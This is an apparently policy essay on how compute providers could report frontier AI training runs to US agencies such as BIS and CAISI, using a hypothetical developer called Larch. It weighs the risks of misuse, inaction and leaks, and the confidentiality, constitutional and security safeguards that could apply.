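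The worry is plausible. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security reports speculation that the June order was aimed at Anthropic, though Amazon's findings gave officials another reason to act. Because the order was secret and had no published standard, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that getting through such a process might depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

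Reporting by compute providers could make it easier for governments to treat AI developers unequally, because it would reveal more about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, than about rivals that own theirs.

The Super Intelligence Force is a reasonable body to write general plans, but it would be a poor choice to receive reports about named companies' unfinished models. Its leaders report directly to the president and his chief of staff, and one of its leaders heads the Federal Trade Commission, which also investigates AI companies.

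Career staff at BIS or CAISI would be a better choice, with a rule requiring them to ask every company the same first questions once its training run reaches a certain size. They could record each request from a political appointee to see a report, and an inspector general could check the record. These safeguards would make misuse riskier for the people involved, but they couldn't stop a president determined to punish a company, who would have many other ways to do it.

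Fear of misuse also affects what companies volunteer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they hear about and miss what developers conceal. If a developer found that its next model could help to design a pathogen, the June order might make it hesitate to tell federal officials. A provider's report doesn't depend on the developer's trust in the government, so officials would still know that the training run existed, though they would have to learn about this capability some other way.

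### Notice that leads to nothing

The most likely failure is inaction rather than misuse, where an analyst files a report and nobody calls Larch. This could be worse than having no reports, because Congress might assume that someone was monitoring frontier training.

Wasil and colleagues propose a permanent office for AI emergencies, modelled on the White House's pandemic office. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans and alert the president's security advisers. Each report would then have an obvious place to go, but the office might lose its staff or influence under the next president. In its first week, the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's scheme for collecting developers' safety-test results, more than a year before Mythos made officials want that kind of information.

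Drills are cheaper and don't require a new office. Before any reporting law exists, officials could send a made-up report like Larch's to BIS and see how long it took to reach CAISI, whether anyone at the NSA knew what to do with it, and who eventually phoned the company. If the report never reached the right people, officials could fix the process before asking providers to file real ones.

Congress could also require BIS to record what it did with each report and when. After two years, lawmakers could count how many reports had led to a test, a security briefing or even a conversation that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If the number was close to zero, they could end the reporting requirement.

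## Keeping reports confidential

Anyone in government who reads Larch's report could leak it, and anyone who broke into the computer storing it could steal it. The report would be valuable to outsiders even without code, training data or test results, especially before Larch releases the model in September.

### Who would want to read one

A rival could work out from the January notice that Larch was planning a run of roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and would probably have a model ready in the second half of the year. The rival could then hurry its own release, or sign up customers before Larch had anything to offer them. The April update would show that Larch had paid for 30 more days, which suggests either that the run was going slowly or that early results justified a bigger one.

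A trader who learned of the $390 million contract in January could also profit by buying shares in the cloud provider before it announced the deal. Insider-trading law applies to officials and the people they tip off, but prosecutors could enforce it only if they noticed the trade.

A foreign intelligence service would care most about the site. Satellite maps already show where the large data centers are, but a spy who read the closing report would learn that Larch's newly trained weights were probably in a particular building in Texas around June 18.

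Foreign developers may not want the US government itself to see reports about them. Allison and Triolo see a parallel with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made it easier for American courts to get data from servers abroad and caused a backlash in France. They also think worries about cloud reporting could help European privacy activists challenge the legality of data transfers to the United States.

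Some of these facts stop being sensitive much sooner than others.

| Fact | Who would want it | When it stops being sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and number of chips | Rivals and investors | Often at release, if the developer announces them |
| Start and end dates | Rivals and investors | Mostly at release |
| Extensions and stoppages | Rivals | Possibly not for years, if they show how the developer works |
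| Site and its security | Foreign intelligence services | When the developer leaves the site |
| Owners' birth dates and home addresses | Criminals and foreign intelligence services | Hardly ever |

The cloud company that files the report may also compete with the developer, as Google or Microsoft would with Larch. Heim and colleagues noted that American and British regulators were already looking into such relationships, but expected oversight through compute providers to have a limited effect on competition because it would involve only a few very large customers. But those customers are the ones the cloud companies compete with, so their small number isn't very reassuring.

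A better reason to expect little harm is that the provider would already know everything in a short report except the customer's answers about ownership, purpose and the planned start of the run. Larch could send those answers directly to BIS, with a reference number to match them to the provider's form.

### Laws against disclosure

In the United States, a report's legal protection depends partly on which law required it. BIS used the Defense Production Act for its 2024 survey of developers. The act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, prohibits disclosing information that the president considers confidential or that the company supplying it has asked to keep confidential. The president can lift this protection only by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who wilfully breaks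 the rule faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

The clause fits provider reports badly because it was written for companies reporting on themselves. The right to request confidentiality belongs to whoever supplies the information, which would be the cloud company, not Larch. The clause also doesn't punish officials for carelessness alone.

The clause also does not expressly forbid sharing a report with other agencies. In 1953, Congress did add a paragraph barring officials from disclosing unpublished price-control records to the public or to any other federal agency except the Justice Department, though Congress could still see them. Congress deleted the paragraph in 1992.

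The protection can also expire, because the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* makes this part of the Act temporary. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave September 30, 2026, as the next expiry date for most of the Defense Production Act's powers and described a House bill that would extend them to 2031.

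The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a stopgap law on September 3 that extended defense-production powers and many other programmes. In an August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), neighbouring extensions ran only to December 11, so those powers may need renewing again in December.

If the law lapses, the president's power to demand information is written to continue for two years, but the confidentiality clause has no such wording. A company might therefore have to keep filing reports without being sure that the clause still protects them.

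The Trade Secrets Act is permanent and would cover reports under any of these laws. It makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and offenders can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. But Congress wrote it mainly for serving officers and employees, so it is unclear how far it restrains contractors or officials who have left for a rival laboratory.

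Journalists and competitors can request reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is required.

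A provider report should normally meet this standard if BIS promises confidentiality on the form. A developer would have a weaker claim to secrecy for figures about its cluster that it has already published. Since 2016, agencies have also had to identify a foreseeable harm before withholding a record, and courts disagree about what that means for commercial information. Agencies normally warn the company that submitted a business record before releasing it. The cloud company submits the provider report, so a reporting law should require agencies to warn Larch too.

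Information that BIS collects under its November 2026 remote-access rule has stronger protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licence applications and required reports from public release unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still obtain them, and a full committee can vote to disclose them. The emergency powers behind BIS's January 2024 cloud proposal have no comparable clause, so the confidentiality of those reports would have depended on the Trade Secrets Act, the exemption for commercial information and any promises BIS made in its own rules.

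Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. It goes further than the American laws by also requiring them to ask only for strictly necessary data, secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. A developer that gave notice in January could therefore argue with the Commission about when its model should appear on the list.

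### The constitutional objection

Keeping reports confidential won't satisfy a customer who thinks the government has no right to the information. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how customers and providers might challenge a reporting rule under the US Constitution.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but a company that searches its customers' files mainly to help the government can become the government's agent. Lu argues that Amazon, Microsoft or Google could become one if a law made them inspect training data. All three offer encryption that can keep their own staff from reading customers' files, and there is no public sign that they examine what customers are training. A provider that began inspections only because of the law would therefore find it hard to claim an independent business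 reason for them.

The customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks encryption supports that expectation, as a lock on a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He argues that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected.

Lu expects the Fourth Amendment not to protect a provider's own business records of how much compute a customer bought and used. The argument is by analogy with *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that telephone users had no protected privacy in the numbers they dialled because they had given those numbers to the phone company.

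The Supreme Court has since narrowed this rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected phone-location records, partly because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and the phone creates the records automatically. That reasoning doesn't fit a company that has negotiated a lease on 100,000 chips. A closer precedent is the Court's 1974 decision upholding a requirement that banks report large cash transactions.

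Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits laws that force people to speak. Courts usually allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a report of when a run took place and how much compute it used would pass, but a provider's opinion on whether the model could help hackers might not. BIS's January 2024 proposal came close to requiring such an opinion, because it covered only models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

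Lu sees the greatest difficulty with a law requiring providers to write software that bypasses their customers' encryption, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. Other lawyers reply that purely functional code expresses nothing. Lu answers that encryption also expresses the cloud companies' public commitment to privacy. This seems a stretch, because a company can advertise almost any product feature as an expression of its values. Early visibility doesn't require settling the point, because a provider can count chip-hours without decrypting anything.

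Lu's objections therefore mostly don't apply to a report built from billing records, though no court appears to have ruled on one. It is less clear whether they apply to the specimen's entries from chip counters and network logs. Those entries don't reveal code or data, and some providers already collect them for maintenance. But if a provider installed a workload classifier only because the law required it, a customer could argue that the provider was searching on the government's behalf. Lawmakers could avoid most of this risk by making such measurements optional and accepting the wider range of possible compute use that comes from estimating it from an invoice.

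Providers could also ask for consent in the lease. Courts disagree about whether accepting a company's standard terms counts as consent to a search, partly because few people read them. This is much less of a problem at frontier scale, since Larch's lawyers would have read a $390 million contract.

### Chemical plants and bank reports

Under a federal anti-terrorism programme, American chemical plants had to report their dangerous chemicals, security weaknesses and plans for fixing those weaknesses. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, kept these reports in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Days earlier, CISA had issued an emergency directive telling other federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's devices.

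CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything. The agency had encrypted the data, and it said the intruder didn't have access to the keys. Even so, that June it warned companies that the intruder might have seen their security assessments and plans. Congress had let CISA's authority to run the programme expire in July 2023, but the agency was still storing sensitive reports six months later.

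The case shows that even an agency that advises others on security can leave a device exposed. It is a good argument for encrypting compute reports, setting dates for deleting them and keeping them off systems connected to the internet.

The FinCEN Files leak came from inside the government. Banks send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they think a customer may be laundering money. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser there, began passing reports to a BuzzFeed News journalist in 2017. Federal agents arrested her in October 2018 but didn't recover the documents. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 reports, covering about $2 trillion in transactions.

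Edwards faced up to five years in prison, five times the maximum under the Defense Production Act's clause, and received six months. She described herself as a whistleblower, and people who believe they are exposing wrongdoing may be especially hard to deter. The journalists found that banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported, so the leak had public value. Congress could reduce the temptation to leak compute reports by publishing how many BIS receives and follows up on each year and giving staff a safe way to complain to an inspector general.

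Bank reports are also much harder to keep confidential than compute reports would be. FinCEN receives millions of them a year, and officials across many agencies can search them. Frontier reporting might produce about 170 filings a year, plus those for other large orders, and a dozen people could handle them all. But a leaker could still do serious harm with a photograph of one page of a compute report, which could expose Larch's plans.

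### What each safeguard costs

Most safeguards make the reports somewhat less useful, but the loss varies greatly.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What officials lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Harm from any leak | Little if BIS drops card numbers and home addresses; a lot if it drops dates |
| Ranges in place of exact figures | Precise comparisons by rivals | Checks on the developer's own figures |
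| Delayed sharing | Leaks by additional readers before release | Warning time |
| Classified storage | Hacking and spying | Speed, and help from staff without clearances |
| Access logs | Copying by insiders | Almost nothing |
| Deletion dates | Theft of old reports | Evidence about trends and later models |
| Limits on use by other agencies | Unrelated investigations and extra leaks | Evidence of other offences |
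| Records left with the provider | Theft from a central database | Early warning, if nobody knows to ask |

Lu points out that reporting may be less useful if regulators receive less information. Leaving out chip counts would have that effect. Dropping fields such as login times and founders' home addresses is the easiest choice in the table, because they add almost nothing to what officials know about a training run.

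Ranges are a worse trade-off. Suppose the form gave Larch's chip count only as 50,000 to 200,000. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the estimate for 90 days would be from 1.6 to 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials would still recognise a frontier run, but if Larch told them it had 60,000 chips when it had 100,000, they couldn't detect the lie. A rival who stole the report would still learn Larch's name and schedule. Ranges make more sense in summaries for Congress or allied governments.

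The effect of a delay depends on who has to wait. If BIS held Larch's report for 90 days before showing it to CAISI, the testers would have 143 days' warning instead of 233. Waiting until after the release to send Congress a summary wouldn't shorten the testers' warning.

Classified storage would keep the reports off ordinary networks, but CAISI staff without security clearances couldn't read them, and officials would have a harder time discussing them with Larch. With only three or four filings a week, BIS could instead keep individual reports on an encrypted computer with no internet connection. BIS could classify the combined list of every developer's runs, which would be far more useful to a spy than any single report.

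Access logs cost almost nothing, but someone has to read them. They would reveal an employee who opened 50 files in an evening, though they would be much less useful against an analyst who had a good reason to open Larch's file and then told a friend the start date.

Officials may want old reports when a developer builds another product on the same base model. BIS could delete the site and ownership details a year after the closing report but keep the developer's name, the dates and the compute total for longer. Federal law restricts the destruction of government records, so the National Archives would have to approve this deletion schedule.

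Rules for sharing reports with other agencies should name the permitted recipients and purposes. CAISI could use a report to plan tests and the FBI could use it to warn Larch about spies, but tax and antitrust investigators would need a court order. These rules would also make political misuse harder. But officials who noticed evidence of an unrelated offence might be unable to pass it on, so Congress would probably want an exception for serious crimes.

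The provider could send the short report automatically and keep back only the payment records, network logs and ownership documents, which it would store for a fixed period and hand over if BIS asked. BIS might have to wait 15 days for answers to its questions, the deadline in its cloud proposal. Someone who broke into BIS would still learn which developers were training where and when, but wouldn't get their owners' identity papers or records of who had logged in.
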